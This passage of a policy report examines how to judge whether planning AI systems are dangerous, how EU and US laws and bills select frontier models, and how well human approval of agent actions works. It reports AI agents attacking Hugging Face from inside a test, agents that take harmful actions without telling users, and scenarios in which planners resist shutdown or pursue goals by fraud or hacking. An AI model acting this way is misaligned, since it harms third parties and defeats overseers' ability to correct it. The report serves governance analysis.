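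The worst harm a system could do, through error or misuse, comes closest to what "dangerous" means, but this criterion is not enough on its own. If a weather model missed a hurricane, thousands of people could die, but they would be no safer if the model didn't exist. Anderljung and colleagues' comparison with what people could do without a model is useful for this reason. Assessors can also overlook harms that nobody has imagined. Someone who judged OpenAI's July agents by the harm that a set of test exercises could do would not have expected them to attack Hugging Face.

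### Seven systems compared

The entries below describe typical systems of each kind.

| System | Range | Actions | Models people | Acts without approval | Easy to redirect | Worst harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand forecaster | one task | none | no | no | no | waste or empty shelves |
| Weather model | one field | none | no | no | no | deaths after a missed warning |
| Chess engine | one game | fixed | only as opponents | yes, on the board | no | a lost game |
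| Power-grid scheduler | one task | fixed | no | partly | no | a regional blackout |
| Trading algorithm | one field | fixed | yes, other traders | yes, within limits | no | a market crash |
| Military planning aid | one field | fairly open | yes, the enemy | no | partly | mass deaths |
| General-purpose agent | many fields | open | yes | depends on its permissions | yes | depends on the scenario, up to mass deaths |

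The worst harm a system could cause should work more like a multiplier than like one more criterion to count. The other five criteria affect how many ways something can go wrong, which hardly matters if the worst result is a lost game. Counting the criteria each system meets would give silly results. The chess engine would rank as more dangerous than the weather model because it makes its own moves, and the trading algorithm would rank about equal to the military planning aid.

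The general-purpose agent differs from the rest because nobody can list in advance what it might be used for. An engineer can write down most of the ways a grid scheduler could fail and test for them, but can't do the same for an agent that books flights for one customer and looks for software flaws for another.

The military planning aid is the most awkward case. It is narrow, and a commander approves its plans, but it could contribute to more deaths than anything else in the table except the general-purpose agent. It is meant to help people use force, so the main questions are who has it and what rules they follow, and testing it for hidden capabilities would do little to answer them.

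### Harm from narrow systems

Narrow forecasting systems already hurt people, usually because their predictions are wrong or people use them badly. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, gives several examples. In one, Toronto used a system in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the system.

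In another case, a hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find out who was most at risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Patients with asthma had died less often than others, but only because asthma is so dangerous with pneumonia that hospitals automatically gave them extra care. The forecast was statistically right, but acting on it could have killed people if testers hadn't found the problem in time.

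A system can also do harm without making mistakes. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each recommendation had little effect by itself, and the harm came from many landlords using the same software. The algorithm had one task and a fixed kind of output, so most of the six criteria would not flag it.

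Rules for particular sectors suit these cases better. A health regulator can require a hospital to test a model on its own patients, and a competition authority can investigate landlords who set rents through shared software. Assessing whether Toronto's beach system could escape human control would not have been useful.

Regulators may neglect these ordinary harms. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, complained that the first draft of the EU Code favoured theoretical safety risks over evidenced risks to fundamental rights. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee drew a similar contrast in May 2025, calling the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. That description looks dated for cyber-attacks after the July 2026 breach, though it still fits the catastrophic scenarios. CDT's complaint is a good argument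 for enforcing the sector rules properly, but not for putting a faulty beach forecast in the same category as a model that can plan a cyber-attack.

### Changing the shop's system one step at a time

The cake shop example can show where ordinary software ends. At first, the shop's program only forecasts demand, and a manager decides what to order. When the program starts to recommend stocking 117 cakes, it has gone from forecasting to planning, but none of the six criteria has changed. The manager still decides, and the worst result is still a bad order.

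Next, the shop lets the program place orders without approval, as long as they never take the stock above 150 cakes. This cap keeps the damage from a fault small. If the program filled the freezer to 150 every night, the average cost would rise from $28 a day to about $50. Without a cap, the same kind of fault could make the program order a million cakes and bankrupt the shop, but even that would not be a disaster for the public.

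The shop then wants a system that negotiates with suppliers. This system has to predict how people will respond, and it has a much wider range of actions because it can write any message. For instance, it might bluff about a rival supplier's offer.

A stock program can't hold a conversation, so the shop will probably use a general-purpose model. That model can also do a wider range of tasks and is easier to redirect, even if the owner notices only that the cakes are cheaper. If the model can plan a break-in, the shop's system can too, and only the provider's safeguards and the shop's own limits on what the system may send and spend restrain it.

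Finally, the shop gives a general-purpose agent access to company funds and tells it to raise market share over three years. The agent can now take almost any action, and the worst harm it could cause is far greater. It could lower prices and open new branches, but the instruction also doesn't rule out selling cakes below cost until a competitor closes, inventing a story about food poisoning, or breaking into the competitor's computers to copy its price list.

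The argument that a capable planner would resist control also applies to the three-year goal, since the owner might decide after a year to aim for profit instead. It is much less clear whether any current model could run such a campaign well, and time horizons are poor evidence about this.

Hardly anyone would call the recommendation program dangerous. A cautious accountant might object to unapproved orders, but only because they put the shop's money at risk. An assessor concerned with severe harm could reasonably draw the line at either of two later points. The company that provides the model should draw it where the shop adopts a general-purpose model to negotiate, because the provider can't know which customers will later give the model control of their bank accounts. Someone assessing only the shop's own system should draw it at the three-year instruction, because the shop's limits keep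 the possible harm small until then. Both can be right, because the provider is assessing the model and the other assessor is assessing one use of it.

### A bright line or a judgement

With a single bright-line criterion, a company knows before it builds a system whether the rules apply, and a regulator with few staff can enforce them. An assessor also has less room to play down a result when the company is in a hurry to release its model. However, all six criteria flag some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and companies can design around a single criterion. If it were "acts without approval", a company could add an approval button and let its staff click it without reading what they were approving.

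Combining criteria can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each criterion flags 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous systems flagged | Harmless systems flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chosen criterion | 80% | 20% |
| Any of the six | over 99% | 74% |
| At least four of the six | 90% | 2% |
| All six | 26% | under 0.01% |

These percentages are invented, and real criteria overlap, so the gain in practice would be smaller. For example, systems with a wide range are usually easy to redirect, so knowing that a system is easy to redirect adds little once its range is known. The criterion for worst harm should also carry more than a sixth of the weight. But the calculation shows why an assessor should avoid both extremes, since requiring every criterion misses most of the dangerous systems and accepting any one of them covers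 most ordinary software.

The ACM Europe TPC, which objected that the Code's wording covered ordinary software, also suggested a remedy. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), it asked the drafters to explain when planning and forecasting should count as dangerous. It repeated the request in its *Comments* of January 2025 because the second draft had taken up eight of its twelve recommendations but not this one.

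The best reply to the objection is that the chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Under a recital, signatories should also interpret the list of risk sources in light of the probability and severity of harm in cases of doubt. This brings in the worst-harm criterion, which the list itself doesn't mention.

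That answers the objection for the cake shop, but not completely. ACM Europe TPC also wanted the Code to apply to models of other kinds of data, such as time series. A model trained on time series from many fields could be both general-purpose and a forecaster, even if it only predicted harmless things such as river levels. Only the requirement that a model be among the most advanced would exclude it. The law currently presumes that a model meets this requirement if training it took more than a set amount of computing power, and the drafters warn that hundreds of models could exceed that amount within a few years. Clearer wording would therefore still be useful.

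ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, proposed a different limit in its response to the first draft. It wanted the Code to include only sources of risk that are foreseeable and reasonably related to a model's intended uses. Its response doesn't mention planning or forecasting, but the limit would apply to them. Foreseeability is a sensible condition, because otherwise assessors could speculate without limit. The intended-use condition works well for a stock program, which has only one intended use, but badly for a general-purpose model. No provider intends its model to help with a cyber-attack, so the condition would exclude the scenarios in which planning skill is most worrying.

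Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company's comments on the first draft, raises a related worry about addressing systemic risks only at the model level, without regard to context. The worry is justified for some of the six criteria. A provider can test its model's range, its grasp of how people respond and how easily a user can redirect it. But the provider often can't see which actions a customer has allowed or who approves them, so the customer has to judge those.

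A sensible compromise is to use a bright-line rule to decide which companies must carry out an assessment, and several criteria within the assessment itself. Specific tests make judgement easier to check. Open Philanthropy generally prefers tests of particular dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-offence, to tests of general skills that might lead to them, such as programming. For planning, this means testing whether a model can plan and carry out an intrusion from start to finish, and giving less weight to how well it plans in general.

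The Code's entry could also be narrower. It might cover only planning, forecasting or strategising that works across unrelated fields, takes account of how people will respond, and materially helps to cause a severe harm that the assessor has specified. That would exclude the first six systems in the comparison and the model that predicts river levels. It would also exclude the program that can only attack power stations, but the Code already lists offensive cyber capabilities separately.

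## How laws and bills decide which models are covered

The Code's entry on planning applies only to models that meet two legal tests, neither of which mentions planning. Most AI safety laws work similarly. They first select models by generality, training compute, and developer size. They then consider whether a model can do anything dangerous, and usually require the developer to determine that.

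### The European tests

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can competently do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act sets no threshold for generality, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model should count as general-purpose if training it took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

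The Commission chose training computation, usually called "training compute", because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. For language models of the usual design, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches $10^{23}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. With the same data, a model with 100 billion parameters would take $10^{25}$ operations and one with a trillion would take $10^{26}$. Those are the other two thresholds that matter below.

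The cake shop's program needs about 10,000 operations to find the mean and standard deviation of ten years of daily sales, which is a factor of $10^{19}$ below the lowest of these thresholds. Even a big retailer's neural network, with ten million parameters and a billion training examples, would need only about $6\times10^{16}$ operations to train.

Compute alone wouldn't exclude every narrow system, so the Commission also gives examples. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations specifically to model the weather or to play chess is not general-purpose, because it can't generate language, images or video and does only a narrow set of tasks. A speech transcriber trained with the same amount of compute does generate text, so it meets the rule of thumb, but the Commission still excludes it because it can only transcribe. Conversely, a model that doesn't meet the rule of thumb still counts as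 general-purpose if it is unusually general.

This helps with the case ACM Europe TPC raised of a model trained on time series from many fields. Such a model produces numbers rather than language, so it would not meet the rule of thumb however much compute its developer used. The Commission could include it only if it found the model exceptionally general.

The Code's safety chapter covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can contest the presumption, for instance by showing weak benchmark results, but it has to supply the evidence. DLA Piper, a law firm, points out that it can be hard to show that a model will not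 develop some unexpected ability.

A provider can't get its model out of the group by pointing to safeguards, because the European Commission treats these as part of managing the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. It would presumably treat a promise of human approval the same way. This seems right, since a safeguard is part of the model's setting rather than its capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this power as a way to cover models that pose systemic risks without reaching the threshold.

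The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change over time. A model that could plan a serious cyber-attack might therefore stop counting as one of the most advanced once other models became much better at planning such attacks. It would still be just as dangerous unless potential victims had improved their defences.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

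### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office, groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related statute.

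Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which had the same compute threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with other members of both parties. It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training, including any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reaches $10^{26}$ operations. The bill sorts developers into tiers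 by size, and each tier carries its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly audit |
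| Very large | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

A large developer's plan has to include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyber-attack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Planning and forecasting aren't mentioned, so they matter only if they contribute to one of these kinds of incident, much as under the Code. The developer chooses its own thresholds, although a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plan.

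Because the definition covers models "designed" for general output, someone who trained a model from scratch purely to attack power stations could argue that it isn't covered. This loophole is probably small in practice, because the easiest way to build such a model would be to fine-tune a general one, and the compute used to train the original would count.

The size tiers show which companies can afford the paperwork, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A company must meet both conditions to leave the lowest tier, so one that had spent $5 billion on development and sold almost nothing would stay there, however capable its model was. It would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a plan for preventing them.

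### Gates without a test of generality

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would cover any AI system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its definition of AI includes software that makes predictions. The developer would have to take part in a federal testing programme and could not release the system without doing so. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a system to be general-purpose, so it would cover a weather model trained above the threshold as well as a chatbot.

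No ordinary forecasting model is trained with anywhere near $10^{26}$ operations, so this problem is only theoretical for now. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill addressed it with a fast-track exemption for narrow AI. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices. To be covered, the operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a covered system after certain incidents.

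The amount of compute a dollar threshold allows depends on the price of computing. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about $7\times10^{25}$ operations. If the price halves, a developer can train with twice as much compute before the bill applies. A new flagship model also has no earnings from the previous year, so the revenue condition would exempt it when it was least understood, unless regulators treated it as a continuation of an older system.

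### A forecaster and an agent at each gate

The table below applies these tests to the cake shop's forecaster from earlier and two other systems. The giant sales forecaster is an imaginary model that a large company trained only on sales figures, using $2\times10^{26}$ operations. The last column covers a general-purpose agent built on a language model that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue trained with the same amount of compute.

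| Rule | Cake-shop forecaster | Giant sales forecaster | General-purpose agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose model | no | no, it generates only numbers | yes |
| EU, systemic risk | no | no, because it isn't general-purpose | presumed |
| SB 53 and RAISE | no | no, it isn't a foundation model | yes |
| FRONTIER Act | no | no, its output isn't general | yes |
| S. 2938, testing programme | no | yes | yes |
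| AI Kill Switch Act | no | yes, if it earns enough from customers | yes, if it earns enough from customers |

The ordinary forecaster meets none of the tests for coverage, so the fear that these laws would burden routine business software is mostly unfounded. The imaginary forecaster shows that laws need a test of generality as well as a compute test to exclude narrow systems reliably.

The last column describes the language model and its developer, since none of these tests depends on what a customer does with the agent. If the cake shop gives its agent access to company funds and three years to raise market share, every entry stays the same. The shop doesn't become a provider under the EU rules either, because a customer who modifies a model generally becomes one only by using more than a third of the original training compute, and writing an instruction uses no training compute.

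Fine-tuning can also stay below that limit. DLA Piper reports having seen institutions quickly change what a model can do, using modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The firm gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, and it means a customer could add a dangerous skill without taking on a provider's duties.

### Whether the gates would have caught the July breach

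An unreleased internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which is awkward for laws written mainly with products in mind.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not cover the breach.

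The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the prototype, though the prototype's training would still have to exceed $10^{26}$ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and a large developer must decide whether a model is fit for internal use. The Act counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests.

Under the EU rules, whether the prototype is covered depends on which training run it came from. The AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model. The provider's duties would therefore extend to the prototype if it came from the same run as a product on sale in the EU, but a prototype with its own training run could well fall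 outside the definition.

### Definitions that mention autonomy or planning

A few texts describe something like long-horizon planning, usually when they define superintelligence. The definition in S. 2938 covers AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can operate autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives; it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains; and it could modify itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

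The reference to long stretches of time does little to exclude ordinary software, since the cake shop's program could order stock unattended for ten years. That program is not covered because a freezer is not an open-ended environment and keeping it stocked is not a broad objective. These two criteria are close to the range and open-ended actions that separated dangerous planners from ordinary ones in the comparison of seven systems.

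But a developer's duties under S. 2938 don't depend on this definition. The bill would require developers to join the testing programme based on their compute, and its description of autonomous planning would matter only afterwards, when the programme helps Congress judge whether systems might reach superintelligence. The officials running the programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

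One proposal goes further and would ban the development of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar released on 3 September 2026, defined superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains, or could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Developing such a system could bring up to 20 years in prison.

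The wording had changed by the time Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could "destroy or disempower humanity". The definition no longer mentions planning, so a narrow model that designed a sufficiently lethal pathogen might meet it even if it couldn't plan anything. The other half of the definition became harder to meet, because a system now has to exceed people in most domains, whereas some current models could arguably match them across a broad range.

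A third description appeared in November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the bill defines superintelligence by criteria that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. All three descriptions may be partial summaries of one long definition. Still, a developer facing prison would need to know which abilities count and what level of each meets the definition.

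Other lawmakers who want a capability test have mostly chosen recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of it until other safeguards are in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements on recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act. This capability is probably easier to regulate than planning, because a company knows how much of its research it has handed to AI, while nobody records how far ahead a model plans.

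### Where the bills stand

None of these federal bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when its sponsors introduced it in September 2025. Sanders and Casar have introduced their ban in both houses. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

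The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in November, but its final form is uncertain. As introduced, it would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says that clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Her November outline would override only weaker state laws, but Politico reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

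President Trump could veto any of these bills. According to Common Dreams, he told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in. For now, the rules that bind developers are those of the EU and a few states.

### What training compute misses

The big advantage of compute over any test of capability is that a developer knows it before training, while a test can only be run once there is a model. Training a large model takes months of planning and a budget for chips, so the company can tell a regulator before it starts.

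Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. If the compute needed for some capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take $10^{25}$ in about two years. A model good enough to plan a large cyber-attack could then fall below every American threshold and be just as dangerous.

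The FRONTIER Act handles this badly. It directs the responsible official to consider more efficient algorithms when setting the compute threshold but allows only increases, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. The bill's strongest power, an emergency order to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, applies only to frontier models. The government therefore couldn't use it on a highly capable model below the threshold, even if that model were more capable than some above it. The EU's approach is better because the Commission can adjust its threshold and designate individual models below it.

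Spending on AI is growing so fast that thousands of harmless models could eventually exceed $10^{26}$ operations, and regulators with small staffs can't read thousands of risk reports. Laws should address this by providing a way to exempt harmless models, as the EU does with its rebuttable presumption, instead of by raising the threshold or ruling out a lower one.

Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does after training. A language model with $N$ parameters uses roughly $2N$ operations for each token it generates. If a thousand agents with 100 billion parameters each generate ten million tokens, they use about $2\times10^{21}$ operations in total. This is only 0.02% of the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, so adding run-time computing to the total would change almost nothing. Yet a small amount of run-time computing can make a large difference to what agents achieve. The July breach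 showed that many agents working together can do things that one of them probably couldn't.

### What tests of capability would need

A law could instead define coverage by capability, but whether a model is covered could then depend on how the capability is measured. For long-horizon planning, a legislator might choose a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, a working week. METR has three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scores cheating. The model would be exempt under the lowest estimate and covered under the other two, so its developer could cite the lowest to argue that the law doesn't apply.

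Vaguer terms avoid false precision but give developers less warning about which models are covered. Neither the EU's "significant generality" nor S. 2938's "long stretches of time" has an agreed measure. The ability to disempower humanity is even harder to assess because nobody can test it directly. An assessor would have to infer it from other abilities, and there is no agreement on which combination to look for.

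S. 2938 also uses a broad term. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. If a fault made the cake shop's program fill the freezer to 150 every night, that would count. The testing programme covers only advanced systems, so the shop would not be affected, but the programme's results would be harder to interpret because an ordinary bug and an attempt to disable an off switch would fall under the same heading.

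Most of these laws already come close to the compromise in which a clear rule determines who must carry out an assessment, and the assessment itself relies on judgement. Their main weakness is that developers largely choose their own thresholds for the assessment. The American texts also have no way to cover a dangerous model that used little compute. A power to designate such models would be a modest addition to the FRONTIER Act, but it would need specific capability tests of the kind the bill now leaves to developers and their auditors.

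### Regulating autonomous operation

In the 2025 position paper on autonomous action sequences, Osogami argues that regulators should decide which agents to cover by how autonomously they operate, because compute thresholds miss agents whose abilities come mainly from computation at run time. He prefers to measure autonomy by the sequence of actions an agent takes, which he thinks is more suitable than measures that require observing the state of the agent's surroundings.

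One strength of the proposal is that an operator can log an agent's actions and count how many it takes before a person has to approve the next one. A limit of, say, 50 would apply regardless of the underlying model's size, and it would cover the cake shop's three-year agent, which no compute threshold covers.

A count alone would still be a poor measure of danger. The shop's old ordering program would far exceed the limit, but a model that only writes plans for a terrorist would never reach it. A regulator would also need to judge the worst harm the system could do.

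Agents could also do more with each action. If an agent wrote a program that sent a thousand emails, running it might count as one action. A regulator would have to count effects as well as commands, and so would face some of the difficulty of observing an agent's surroundings that Osogami wanted to avoid.

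## What human-in-the-loop oversight means and how well it works

Limiting how many actions an agent can take without a person's approval only helps if that person would notice a harmful action. Experiments suggest that people often don't, especially after approving many harmless ones.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

Suppose the cake shop's agent is about to email a supplier. With human-in-the-loop oversight, the owner has to approve the email before it goes out. The owner could instead watch the agent work and step in if something looks wrong, or read the sent emails on Friday.

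These arrangements differ most when the owner falls asleep. An agent that needs approval stops, while one that the owner only watches carries on. An owner who reads the emails on Friday can't prevent any harm that week, but may be able to correct some mistakes and change the agent's instructions.

People use "human in the loop" loosely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies it to any approach in which a person can review and steer an agent's actions while it works. That would include an owner who only watches, so a company that promises a human in the loop may not require anyone to approve any of the agent's actions.

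Many people combine several arrangements. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set controls beforehand, plan jobs with the agent, monitor it while it works, and review the work afterwards. Controls set beforehand need the least attention later. For example, if the agent has no access to the shop's bank account, nobody has to watch for strange payments.

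### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, each corresponding to a role for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user keeps control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | the user | the agent acts only on request or after approval |
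| 2 | Collaborator | both | the user can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | the agent, with the user's feedback | the user can pause the agent and ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | the agent | the user helps when the agent gets stuck and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | the agent | the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch |

At level 4 the user is called an "approver", but the agent makes most decisions alone. An agent that needs approval for every action is closer to level 1. At level 5 the user can't correct the agent and can only shut it down.

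Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. In their example, an agent helps with a report on the economic effects of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. At level 1, the user finds and reads the sources while the agent suggests search terms and code. At level 5, the agent does everything and hands over a finished report.

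One proposed way to measure an agent's level is to test it with no help, then add help until it succeeds often enough. This would measure how much help the agent needs to do its job, not how much supervision it needs to be safe. An agent that could empty a company's bank account unaided would do well on this test but still need close supervision.

The same level may mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that other scales rank autonomy by the agent's task performance or by its role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) starts its scale with a system that can carry out a single automated task. It also notes that moving up the scale has a drawback, because oversight has to become less frequent or weaker.

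### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

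- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for uses such as policing and border control.

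Article 14 doesn't apply to general-purpose models themselves, which have their own chapter in the Act. If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the tool is a high-risk system and must comply with Article 14. The cake shop's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, even if it uses the same model.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) places Article 14 alongside separate duties on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after those measures. This role is sensible because a person is more likely to catch an occasional error than a constant stream of them.

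The article's weakness is that it deals much more with what overseers are able to do than with what they actually do. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each employee must handle per hour.

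### What makes oversight meaningful

An overseer needs information, time, skill, authority and a working way to stop the agent. If any of these is missing, approval becomes a formality.

An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) bears on several of these conditions. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

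Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, so people who often delegate work to an agent don't necessarily become better at checking that work.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers are better. But a reviewer who has only ten seconds can't do several minutes of checking and can only approve whatever looks familiar. Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), so an employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily reward the wrong ones.

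Human overseers often lack information because the agent doesn't report it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, on tasks where the harm became clear only when someone combined information from different screens. Agents that took the harmful action rarely told the user about the harm. If the evidence was in an email that the task didn't require them to read, they almost never opened it. A user who approved the final click would have known even less than the agent.

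An overseer can lack authority in practice even when the job description grants it. A junior employee who has to justify every rejection to an impatient manager, but never an approval, will soon approve nearly everything.

A stop button is useless if people learn of a problem too late, as OpenAI did with the July attack, which it discovered about a week afterwards. Stopping an agent also has to leave the systems it was changing in a safe state. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, doctors may find half the records in the old database and half in the new one.

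### Automation bias

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes two experiments that show how strong automation bias can be. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In the 2022 experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse decisions than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

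Both experiments predate current agents and tested advice on individual cases rather than approval of a long series of actions. The result for recruiters is still worrying because it suggests that people check less as models improve. People also make the opposite mistake of discounting correct AI advice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues from earlier evidence of this kind that people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases, and that policies requiring them to do so can make matters worse. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm because a human will sign off on each decision. When something goes wrong, the people who sold or chose the algorithm face less accountability.

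Green's evidence also predates current agents and mostly concerns advice to officials, but the argument about false security applies well to agents. A company that would never let an agent make payments unsupervised might let it do so if an employee has to click "approve". If the employee approves everything, the company takes on nearly all the risk it meant to avoid.

### Whether people and AI do better together

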